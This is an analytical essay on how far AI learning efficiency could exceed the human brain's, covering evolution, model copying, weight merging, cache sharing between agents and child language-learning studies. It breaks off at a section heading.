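Forethought supports its item on fundamental improvements with the example of a giraffe nerve that runs from the brain down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors. As necks grew, evolution could only lengthen the nerve a little at a time, because rerouting it would have required a large change all at once. The brain's learning algorithm could contain similar inefficiencies.

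On the other hand, evolution's search was enormous. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 1e41 FLOP, which is as much computation as 1e17 human lifetimes and 13 OOMs more than the assumed training run for ASARA. The basic machinery of synaptic change is also very old and useful to almost every animal, so selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve it.

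But most of that computation went into animals' daily lives rather than testing designs. Natural selection gets little more information from an animal's life than how many offspring it left. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that selection had added only about 1e8 bits of information to the genome since the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago. Selection also favoured survival and reproduction, and rewarded skill at mathematics or programming at most indirectly. The large variation between people in these skills suggests that the brain's design isn't optimal for such work. Evolution probably found a good general learner but left considerable room for a better researcher.

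### The size of the genome

Forethought's limit of about 1e9 bits on the brain's algorithm, from the size of the genome, matters only if good learning algorithms are long. (The genome has about 3e9 letters of two bits each, so the raw figure is closer to 6e9, but much of it has no known function.)

The learning algorithms we know are short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, has about 600 lines of code, not counting the standard libraries it uses. At 50 characters a line, that is 240,000 bits, about 4,000 times less than the limit. Marcus Hutter also described a short program in 2002 that solves any well-defined problem within a factor of about 5 of the fastest method that can be proved correct, plus a fixed overhead. The overhead is too large for anyone to ever run the program, but its existence shows that a short program can be near-optimal on large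 enough problems.

A longer algorithm can still be better in practice if the extra length contains knowledge. Evolution built some knowledge into people, and Forethought suggests that AI could go much further by writing its knowledge directly into the algorithm, as early AI researchers did.

Building human knowledge into AI systems has a poor record. The best-known attempt is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Its staff wrote tens of millions of facts and rules by hand over several decades. Lenat hoped Cyc would become able to learn the rest by itself, but it never did. In Go, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games by 100 games to 0. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) concludes that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

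AI could write rules far faster than Lenat's staff, so the cost of labour would be less of an obstacle. But people also found it hard to express what they knew as rules, and someone has to learn a fact before writing it down. Like better teaching, writing knowledge into a system makes learning easier for the next system but doesn't make it easier to discover new knowledge.

### What theory implies about a limit

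No known theorem gives a useful upper bound on learning per FLOP. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems. A learner is efficient only because its assumptions fit the world, so the limit depends on how regular the world is, which no theorem can determine.

Information theory gives a floor on the computation needed for learning. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's limit) estimated in 1986 that a person remembers about 1e9 bits over a lifetime. Storing them takes at least roughly 1e9 operations, which is 15 OOMs below the human lifetime anchor. No real learner could come close to this floor, because it would have to know in advance what was worth storing. The floor therefore rules out almost nothing on Forethought's list.

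### Learning algorithms that AI has found

Several groups have used AI to search for better learning rules. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues used a program that mutated and tested short pieces of code. The program found Lion, a simple method for updating weights, which cut the computation needed to train some image models by a factor of up to 5. On language models, Lion performed about as well as the standard method or slightly better.

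*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a population of agents that learned their own update rule. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% in 2025. It did this by speeding up part of the arithmetic, without changing what the models learn.

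Gains from new learning rules often shrink under careful testing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten alternatives to the standard method for training language models, with every method tuned equally well. The best alternatives trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard method, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast.

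Some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) could attribute less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that help equally at every scale. Most of the gains they could explain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with computation.

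An improvement of that type could easily exceed 30. If a new algorithm raised the scaling law's exponent for computation from 0.15 to 0.18 and matched the old one at 1e18 FLOP, then at 1e28 FLOP it would do as well as the old one at 1e30. That is a gain of 100, and it would keep growing with more computation. The transformer is one example of such a change in over a decade of research, and we can only guess whether AI researchers would find another. The low end of 3 requires a much smaller improvement. Lion already exceeded it on some image models, though that gain was relative to other AI methods, not the brain.

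## Copying, merging and sharing what has been learned

Better learning rules would help a single learner, but AI systems can also pass on what one of them has learned in ways that brains can't. They can do this through four different operations.

| Operation | Result | What it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a trained model | Many workers with the same abilities | Training each worker separately |
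| Pooling experience | One model that has learned from the work of many copies | Time |
| Merging weights | One model with some of the abilities of several | Training again on all their data |
| Passing activations | A better-informed colleague on one task | Writing and rereading text |

Forethought's list includes coordination between learners, with a multiplier of 3 to 10, but has no separate item for copying. Copying may well be the largest practical advantage AI workers have over human workers, but whether it belongs on the list depends on what the list measures.

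### The accounting for copying

Training ASARA is assumed to take 1e28 FLOP, equal to 10,000 human lifetimes of learning. If the developer runs a million copies, that is 1e22 FLOP per copy, a hundredth of one human lifetime. A million human experts would need 1e30 FLOP in total, because each has to learn separately. Measured per copy, AI is 100 times more efficient at learning than the brain, whereas the usual comparison of one training run with one lifetime makes it 10,000 times less efficient.

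Copying a model does not change its capability per FLOP of learning. The first copy took 1e28 FLOP to train, and the other 999,999 are no more capable than the first. Copying improves efficiency only if efficiency means learning computation per worker, or work done per FLOP of learning and thinking combined.

The gain is much smaller when the total includes the compute used for thinking. At 1e15 FLOP per second, a year of thinking takes 3.2e22 FLOP for a person or a copy that matches one.

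| Workers | Learning FLOP per worker | Learning and thinking FLOP per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| People with 30-year careers | 1e24 | 6.5e22 |
| 1 copy, for a year | 1e28 | 1e28 |
| 10,000 copies, for a year | 1e24 | 1e24 |
| 1 million copies, for a year | 1e22 | 4.2e22 |
| 1 million copies, for a month | 1e22 | 1.5e23 |

A million copies that work for a year need about 1.6 times less computation per year of work than people do. They could also work around the clock, which would add a factor of about 3. If better software makes the model obsolete after a month, as could happen during a software intelligence explosion, the copies need more than twice as much computation per year of work as people.

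In Epoch AI's formula, economic output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computation used to run the model, T is the computation used to train it, and c is around 1, though very uncertain. Doubling I doubles the number of copies, and so doubles output. If c is 1, doubling T also doubles output, because each copy gets more done per FLOP. A company with twice as many chips can do both and get four times the output, at least until the trade-off between training and running stops holding, typically after a few orders of magnitude.

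The number of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so growth can't come from adding more. But a better learning algorithm has the same effect as a larger T, and copying gives the improvement to every worker at once. Copying therefore increases the value of a gain in training efficiency, but not its size.

Adding copying to Forethought's list as a multiplier of a million would mix two units, capability per FLOP and workers per training run. The list's high end would rise from 14 to 20 OOMs, even though no copy would be any better at research. Converting the units wouldn't justify 6 OOMs either. Forethought counts a doubling of software as any improvement worth twice as many parallel copies, and estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth two such doublings. A million copies is 20 doublings of software, which is equivalent to 10 doublings of training efficiency, or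 3 OOMs.

Including those 3 OOMs would also count the copies twice, because the forecast already includes them separately from its estimate of the limits. The definition of ASARA includes 30 copies for each human researcher, and Forethought's model increases AI research labour in proportion to the level of software.

### Pooling the experience of many copies

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) points out that thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns from all the data. People can pass on knowledge only by getting others to imitate what they say and do, which he calls slow and painful. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. This argument is separate from his doubts about the brain's learning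 rule.

Suppose a particular weight is 2.0 in two copies of a model. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.3, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.1. The average change is +0.1, so both copies move to 2.1. A single model that processed both sets of data before updating the weight would also have moved to 2.1, using the same total computation but taking twice as long.

Developers already train large models this way. A machine running at the brain's 1e15 FLOP per second would need over 300,000 years to do 1e28 FLOP of training, while a data centre a million times faster would need about four months. So pooling explains how AI can get through so much experience before the model is out of date. It doesn't reduce the compute that learning takes, and the 1e28 FLOP already includes the work of all the copies.

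With too many copies, pooling makes learning more expensive. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that training follows a simple trade-off. If a model learns from B examples before each correction, then

steps = S × (1 + B*/B)

examples = E × (1 + B/B*)

S is the smallest possible number of steps, E is the smallest possible number of examples, and B* depends on the task. At B = B*, training takes 2S steps and 2E examples. With nine times as many copies supplying examples, the number of steps falls only to 1.1S, while the number of examples, and therefore the computation, rises to 10E. Beyond a certain point, the examples from additional copies are mostly redundant.

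Pooling is most useful when experience accumulates slowly. In its 2026 essay on data, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras, which would give AI over 300 years of experience in each job in four months. Skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. Learning would also be slower if companies refused to pool their data. Copies of AI already at work could also supply experience, though current models are poor at learning on the job. The gain from longer training already includes both pooled and self-generated experience.

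### How much bandwidth matters

In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt from CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their changes. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to a study of 17 languages by Coupé and colleagues (2019). At that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take about 800 years of non-stop talking.

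This comparison overstates how much bandwidth limits human teaching. At the same rate, a person could say everything they remember, about 1e9 bits on the psychologist Landauer's estimate, in 300 days. The estimate may leave out skills that people can't put into words, but the main obstacle seems to be that a student who hears a fact still has to understand it, connect it to other facts and practise using it, while a copy only has to change its weights to the new values.

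Humans also share a great deal through books and schools. Nobody has to rediscover calculus, and the human lifetime anchor leaves out the computation of authors and teachers. But each person still has to do the computation needed to learn the material. An hour-long lecture takes 3.6e18 FLOP in each listener's brain, regardless of the size of the audience.

Most of Hinton's trillion bits are also unnecessary. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train one model at several distant sites joined by slow connections. Each site trains its own copy for 500 steps before the sites average their changes. With eight sites, this produced as good a model as averaging at every step, with 500 times less communication.

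The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method for *INTELLECT-1* (2024), a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens at up to 14 sites on three continents. Training took about 6e22 FLOP, over 100,000 times less than ASARA's assumed training run, so it is far from showing that the method works at that scale. The method would let a developer combine scattered data centres, which matters when nobody is adding chips, but it would not reduce the computation needed.

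### Merging models that trained separately

Averaging every 500 steps works well. A more extreme approach, called model merging, would train copies separately for months and average them only once, at the end. If this worked perfectly, one copy could study chemistry and another law, and the developer could combine them into a single expert in both with almost no further computation.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, describe the main methods. The simplest is to average the weights. In task arithmetic, the developer subtracts the original model's weights from each specialist's, which leaves a "task vector" of changes, then adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor and adds the result to the original model:

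merged weights = original + s × (sum of task vectors)

If a weight starts at 1.0 and two specialists move it to 1.4 and 0.8, the task vectors are +0.4 and −0.2. Adding both with a scaling factor of 0.5 gives 1.1, the same as averaging the two specialists. But 1.1 may work poorly for both tasks, since one specialist raised the weight much further and the other lowered it. A method called TIES tries to reduce such conflicts by discarding small changes, choosing for each weight the direction with the larger total change, and averaging only the specialists that moved the weight in that direction. Here it would keep the full +0.4 and ignore the −0.2.

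Conflicts become more common as more specialists are merged. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues merged specialist image classifiers. Merged pairs kept an average of 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on their own tasks, while the best merger of all eight classifiers kept 91.2%.

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments on versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 1 to 64 billion parameters, combining up to eight specialists. Larger models were easier to merge and could absorb more specialists. Models made by merging eight large specialists often did better on new kinds of task than a single model trained on all eight subjects together, which is the most encouraging result for merging.

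There are still strongly diminishing returns. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models of up to 72 billion parameters, with specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming. Average error across the nine areas followed

L = F + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, F is a floor that falls with the size of the model, A also depends on size, and b is small. If b is zero, as their theory predicts, five specialists remove 80% of the error above the floor that remains with one, and nine remove 89%. (Error on all nine areas falls as k rises because each new specialist contributes its own subject, even while the merger loses some of each specialist's skill.)

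Under the theory behind the formula, merging can't simply accumulate knowledge because the specialists' shares add up to a fixed total, usually 1, so each of k specialists contributes 1/k of what it learned. Adding specialists makes the estimate of the average change more precise, but the error can't fall below that of a model given exactly that average. A lesson learned by only one copy in a million would enter the merged model at a millionth of its strength. The developer could add the changes at full strength instead, but a million sets of changes would interfere with each other.

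Merging also works less well the more the specialists have learned. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models trained for 2,048 steps were 1.6 points more accurate on their own tasks than models trained for 256 steps, but merging them with several common methods produced models that were about 3 points less accurate. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that when language specialists trained much longer, models merged by simple averaging scored 14 to 23 points lower on average, and up to 45 points lower in mathematics.

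*Model Merging* (2026) explains this by comparing merging with ordinary training. After one pass through the data, a specialist's task vector can be exactly the correction computed from its data at the original weights, so adding the task vectors is like taking one step of joint training. Each later pass starts from weights that the other specialists don't have, so its corrections fit the shared starting point less and less well. *DiLoCo* avoids the problem by recombining the copies every 500 steps.

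According to *Will it Merge?* (2026), merging does less damage on tasks where the original model was already accurate. This is a problem for combining discoveries, because a discovery is something the original model didn't know.

Merging independently made models has given mixed results. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) combined fine-tuned versions of the same original model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, task arithmetic improved on the original in only 20% of merges of two versions, but in every merge of six or more. Although TIES treats conflicts more carefully, its merged models performed about as well as the original.

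Wang and colleagues found that merging specialist models comes close to joint training on all the subjects and adds almost no computation. But training nine specialists, each on a ninth of the data, takes as much computation as training one model on all of it. Merging's multiplier for training efficiency is therefore around 1, although it makes it easier to organise the work and reuse old models.

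### Passing activations in place of words

The fastest way for two running models to share information may be to skip language. When a transformer processes a text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. Together these form the key-value cache, a working memory of the text the model has processed. Normally one model writes a message token by token and the other builds its own cache by reading it. If the second model could use the first one's cache directly, neither step would be necessary.

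*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, LatentMAS. Copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each reasons in internal states rather than words and passes its whole cache to the next, and only the last writes text. Compared with the same team exchanging text, LatentMAS produced 71 to 84% fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%, but the typical gain was much smaller. On a set of easy science questions, accuracy changed by +2.2, −0.3 and +0.4 points for the three model sizes.

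Different models can also exchange caches through a small network that translates between them. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy 3.1 to 5.4% higher than with text messages, at 2.5 times the speed. In one timing, an exchange took under half a second by cache and 1.6 seconds by text, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write 80 tokens. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) cut the translator from 956 to 13 megabytes, and its models communicated 8.5 times as fast as with text. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) blends the two caches without training a translator. The receiving model scored up to 8.6 points higher than it did alone and began its answer up to 12 times sooner than with text.

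Not all models can use each other's caches, the keys and values they store as they read. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) gave one model a passage containing the answer to a question, and gave a second model the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second model answered 18% of the questions unaided and 66.5% when it could read the full passage. When it could consult the first model's cache alongside its own, with a small trained adapter, it did as well as with the full passage. But replacing the second model's keys with very similar ones it had produced on other texts reduced its accuracy to zero. Every attempt to share between different families of models also failed. Copies of ASARA wouldn't have this problem, because copies of the same model can share caches directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes.

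It is less clear that the receiving model uses what the sender worked out. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this in LatentMAS by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. This made almost no difference on standard tests of mathematics and science. Across three sizes of Qwen model, the effect was smaller than the 2.8-point gain that LatentMAS reports over text. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using one from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver evidently benefits from starting with a normal cache, whatever question it came from.

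The result was different when the receiver needed facts that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues made up lists of names and code words, showed them to the sender, and asked the receiver which of four names went with a given word. The main model they tested answered every question correctly with the right cache, but scored 23 to 25% with an irrelevant one, about the same as guessing.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found both effects on a set of hard mathematics problems. Caches raised a small model's score by 15 points, and still raised it by 8.3 points when they came from a different problem. The samples were small, and on easier problems the effects changed direction between two model sizes.

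A research team is more like the test with private facts, since its members read different papers and run different experiments. So the caches would probably carry useful content between copies of ASARA, but it is unclear how much more they would carry than a well-written message. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study in which internal states matched text but never beat it. In the code-word test, putting the facts in the receiver's prompt as text also gave scores of 98 to 100% on all five models, though Cheng and colleagues included this only to check that the task was possible. However, a half-formed idea about why an experiment failed may be harder to write down than a name or code word, and nobody has tested caches on ideas like that.

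### Teams that make the same mistakes

A team of identical copies has a weakness that sharing can't repair. If n people make independent errors of similar size, averaging their judgements gets rid of most of the error. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the team is only as good as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth ten independent judges, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two.

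Even different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. Copies of one model presumably agree more often. Communication can make this worse, because the copies may persuade one another and then treat their agreement as evidence. Zhang and Emu cite work in which communication produced this kind of false consensus. They also cite an analysis of over 1,600 records of AI teams at work, which found that the teams' gains over single models were often minimal.

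Copies can still try different things, since a model's output is partly random and a developer can give each copy different instructions. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had a model attempt real software repairs repeatedly. It solved 16% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, counting a repair as solved if any attempt passed the tests. When there was no automatic checker and the most common answer was chosen instead, extra attempts stopped helping after about 100. Copies are therefore much more useful for searching through possibilities that a program can test than for judging which line of research is promising.

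### What the coordination item measures

Forethought's factor of 3 to 10 for coordination refers to what large teams can achieve. The experiments make a gain of that size plausible for communication speed, but none of them measures a large team's output or shows that a model learns more per FLOP.

Such a gain fits more naturally in a different part of Forethought's model. The model assumes that n researchers working in parallel achieve only as much as n^0.6 researchers would without losses, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. A thousand researchers therefore count as about 63. If perfect coordination removed all of the loss, they would count as 1,000, a 16-fold gain. For the same thousand researchers, a threefold gain would require an exponent of 0.76, and a tenfold gain an exponent of 0.93. The high end looks optimistic, since even copies that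 share every thought have to wait for an experiment to finish before they can learn from it.

Research effort accounts for half of software progress in the model's median case, and computation for experiments accounts for the other half. A team that is 3 to 10 times as effective therefore makes progress about 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast (√3 to √10). Better coordination would help researchers reach the effective limits sooner but wouldn't change those limits, so it shouldn't be counted as a training-efficiency gain. Excluding it lowers Forethought's uncut total by 0.5 OOMs at the low end and 1 OOM at the high end.

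## What human learners do that AI systems do not

Most of Forethought's multipliers describe improvements on a human learner, so they only help an AI that can already learn as well as a person. Today's AI clearly can't, because it learns much less from each piece of experience. How hard that will be to fix depends on why people learn so much more.

### Words heard and words read

The standard comparison comes from the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. He estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month. Children in homes with little talk hear about a tenth as much. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year.

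| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million |
| Five-year-old, a lot of talk at home | 60 million |
| 20-year-old, little talk and no reading | 30 million |
| 20-year-old, a lot of talk and reading | 400 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 400 billion |
| Largest open text collections | 11 to 30 trillion |

(The figures for AI count a token as three quarters of a word.)

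In 2023 Frank put the data gap between humans and language models at three to five orders of magnitude. With the largest current training sets, it is about 4.5 to 6. The gap grew because developers used more text, not because models became worse at learning. A model trained on all that text also knows far more than any 20-year-old, so the gap overstates how much data a model would need to match one.

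A fairer test gives models no more text than a child gets. The BabyLM challenge has done this every year since 2023, with limits of 10 million and 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first round, reports that language models typically need 3 or 4 orders of magnitude more data than children and still do worse than people on many tests. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round.

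The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best models reviewed scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Guessing gives 50%, and individual adults score nearly 90%. By the age of five, after about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. On rarer constructions, which linguists often cite as evidence for innate grammar, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored only 65%, and it did hardly better than chance at forming questions.

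Most of the gap between AI and human learners lies outside grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on child-sized text do about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that learned from trillions of tokens. But they fall well short of people on language comprehension, and they score only a few points above chance on basic knowledge of the world. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) found the same pattern in models trained on recordings from 20 families. Its GPT-2 model scored 67% on a grammar test and 50%, the chance level, on world knowledge. However, that model was trained on only 2.8 million tokens, less than three months of speech in a talkative home.

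### Children learn faster as they go

The newest measurement, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), suggests that children and language models differ in whether their learning accelerates as well as in its speed. The study used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In its model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ. If every exposure to a word counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double between the first and second birthdays. The fitted values of κ were 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 the odds rise about 1,500-fold in that year.

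GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of recorded conversations with children had a κ of around 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and say it the next day. The models never make this shift from learning a word over thousands of exposures to learning one from a few.

Some of the acceleration may come from children's growing ability to pronounce words, since the parents reported the words their children said rather than the words they understood. Frank also mentions better memory, faster processing, and "learning to learn", in which children use the language they know to work out what new words mean.

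Forethought estimates the gain from longer training by applying a language model's scaling law to the brain. If human learning speeds up because of experience, a second lifetime of learning might help more than the law predicts. It might help less if the speedup comes from brain maturation, which eventually stops. Data on children under three can't distinguish between these causes.

### Sight, sound and touch

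People born blind have normal intelligence, which counts strongly against the common reply that words are a tiny part of what a child takes in. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading develop general intelligence despite taking in far fewer words than hearing people.

The argument from deafness is weaker than the one from blindness, because a deaf child in a signing family can see as much language as a hearing child hears. People can learn from very little language, but they need it early. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and those who get no language they can perceive in their first years often have lasting trouble with grammar.

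Sensory data can still help learners that have it. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head, and it learned to match some words to objects. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a newer collection of over 800 hours of video from 31 children. So far, though, adding images hasn't made models trained on child-scale data better at language. In the BabyLM challenge's track for text and images, no entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 also did worse than the organisers' models.

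### What evolution supplied

Frank's first explanation for why humans learn more efficiently is that evolution prepared the brain before it received any data. Infants may be born with some understanding of objects, people and events, or with wiring that lets them acquire it quickly.

Patel objects that the genome is far too small to hold the weights of a trained network, so the weights have to come from experience. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define what a learner is trying to improve.

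He also argues that evolution can't explain why AI needs so much data for each additional skill. Even if a model catches up with evolution by reading trillions of words, it should then learn a new programming language as easily as an educated person does. Instead, AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking criteria. Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't enabled robots to do complex, open-ended work.

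This is Patel's best argument, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. Companies want one model that does thousands of jobs reliably, and a person who has just learned a programming language still makes many mistakes. His point about robots is harder to answer.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce how much experience a learner needs. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple game in which they climbed ladders, avoided spikes and collected a key. The players finished in under two minutes, but it took over 20 minutes when the researchers redrew the game so that none of these objects looked like what they were. This more than tenfold difference doesn't show how much evolution contributed, because the players had learned about keys and ladders during their own lives.

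Studies of grammar haven't settled the question either. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM doesn't refute the idea of innate grammar, because models without built-in grammar still fall short when trained on about as many words as a child encounters. They add that the failure of current models doesn't show that innate grammar is necessary.

If evolution did much of the learning, the human lifetime anchor overstates the brain's learning efficiency, because its 1e24 FLOP excludes evolution's contribution. Suppose an AI developer would need P extra FLOP to find the same prior knowledge. A human-level learner would then require 1e24 + P FLOP, so ASARA, with an assumed 1e28 FLOP of training, would be less far behind the brain in efficiency.

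| Cost of finding the prior (P) | Full cost of a human-level learner | Gap from ASARA, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e24 | 4 |
| 1e26 | 1e26 | 2 |
| 1e28 | 1e28 | 0 |

Counting all 1e41 FLOP of evolutionary history would greatly overstate the compute needed to find the prior, and a developer has to find it only once. Anything that fits in a genome is small enough to copy into every later model, so if 100 training runs reuse a prior that took 1e28 FLOP to find, that works out to 1e26 FLOP per run. A prior that takes a lot of compute to find therefore delays the gains more than it lowers their limit, provided that someone finds it.

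Some useful priors may be easy to find. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models that first learned to predict patterns of coloured cells, each produced by a different hidden rule. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, they learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, a gain of a small fraction of an OOM. The patterns contain no facts about the world, so the models must have learned something more general, such as how to infer a rule from examples.

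### Choosing what to learn, and from whom

Children have some control over the data they learn from. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin found in *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012) that infants look away sooner from events that are very predictable or very surprising, and keep watching those in between. Once children can talk, they also ask for information. In *Children's Questions* (2007), Chouinard counted about 76 such requests per hour when young children were talking with adults. A language model in its main training gets the next page of text whether or not it can already predict what the page contains.

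BabyLM entrants have tried to copy both habits. Bazin and colleagues report that hand-designed orderings of texts from simple to complex gave no consistent benefit, while orderings based on the model's own predictions had a substantial effect. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a larger model acts as teacher. In their example, a student model continues a passage, the teacher corrects the continuation, and the student trains on the correction. A GPT-2 model with this teacher averaged 37.3 across the challenge's tests, compared with 36.2 for one without. A model with a better training method and no teacher scored 43.5. The student couldn't ask questions, so this was a limited test of what children do.

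People also learn by working out what others mean. In an experiment by Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), American infants learned to distinguish two Mandarin speech sounds after 12 sessions with a live speaker. Infants who got the same material on video or audio showed no measurable learning. A child who hears a new word can follow the speaker's gaze and guess what the speaker wants to point out, which rules out most possible meanings at once.

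Direct teaching can't be essential, though. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon who speak very little to young children, yet whose children still learn to talk. Language models don't consistently learn better from speech addressed to children than from other text, perhaps because a transcript leaves out the gaze and gestures that make such speech useful.

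The lifetime anchor leaves out the work of parents and teachers. An AI that learned to ask questions and get tailored answers would first be catching up with people, as would one trained on filtered text. Only gains beyond that point would count towards Forethought's multiplier for better data.

### Replay during sleep

Brains appear to replay the day's experiences during sleep. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region important for new memories, and found that cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. When Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the bursts of activity in which this replay occurs, rats became worse at learning a maze. Replay therefore seems to help learning, but nobody has measured how many extra experiences would give the same benefit.

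AI systems can also learn from the same experience more than once. Game-playing programs have stored and reused past play for over a decade, and language models can read the same text several times. The BabyLM organisers at first allowed unlimited passes over the text, reasoning that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers didn't justify treating remembering a text as equivalent to reading it again. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words has seen a billion words, all in perfect detail. The organisers have since limited models to ten passes because they consider dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

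Replay also reduces Forethought's factor of 3 for relevant data, which comes from counting only 8 of every 24 hours as useful. If a person sleeps for 8 hours and the sleeping brain replays the 16 waking hours evenly, half of the sleep goes to the 8 useful hours. That adds 4 useful hours, for a total of 12, and lowers the factor from 3 to 2.

### Learning new skills without losing old ones

A chemist who learns to drive still knows chemistry. A neural network that trains only on a new task often gets much worse at earlier ones, because this changes weights that the old skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that it affects language models too, and that larger ones forget more.

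The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples, or ones the model writes itself, into the training. This works, but if a model has to rehearse nine old examples for each new one, every lesson takes ten times as much computation.

Work from 2026 has made some progress. In *CLaaS*, a model keeps learning after release from feedback on its work, and rehearses that experience instead of the original training data. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a model for robots that learns to predict its surroundings and can correct those predictions while planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods and finds that none works for everything. Compressing a model's record of earlier work saved computation but barely helped it learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use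 kept up best with changing facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation. But the published evidence for that method is about keeping a network able to learn, which doesn't by itself stop it from forgetting what it learned before. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, and that resetting a few little-used units at a time prevents this.

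### Learning within the context window

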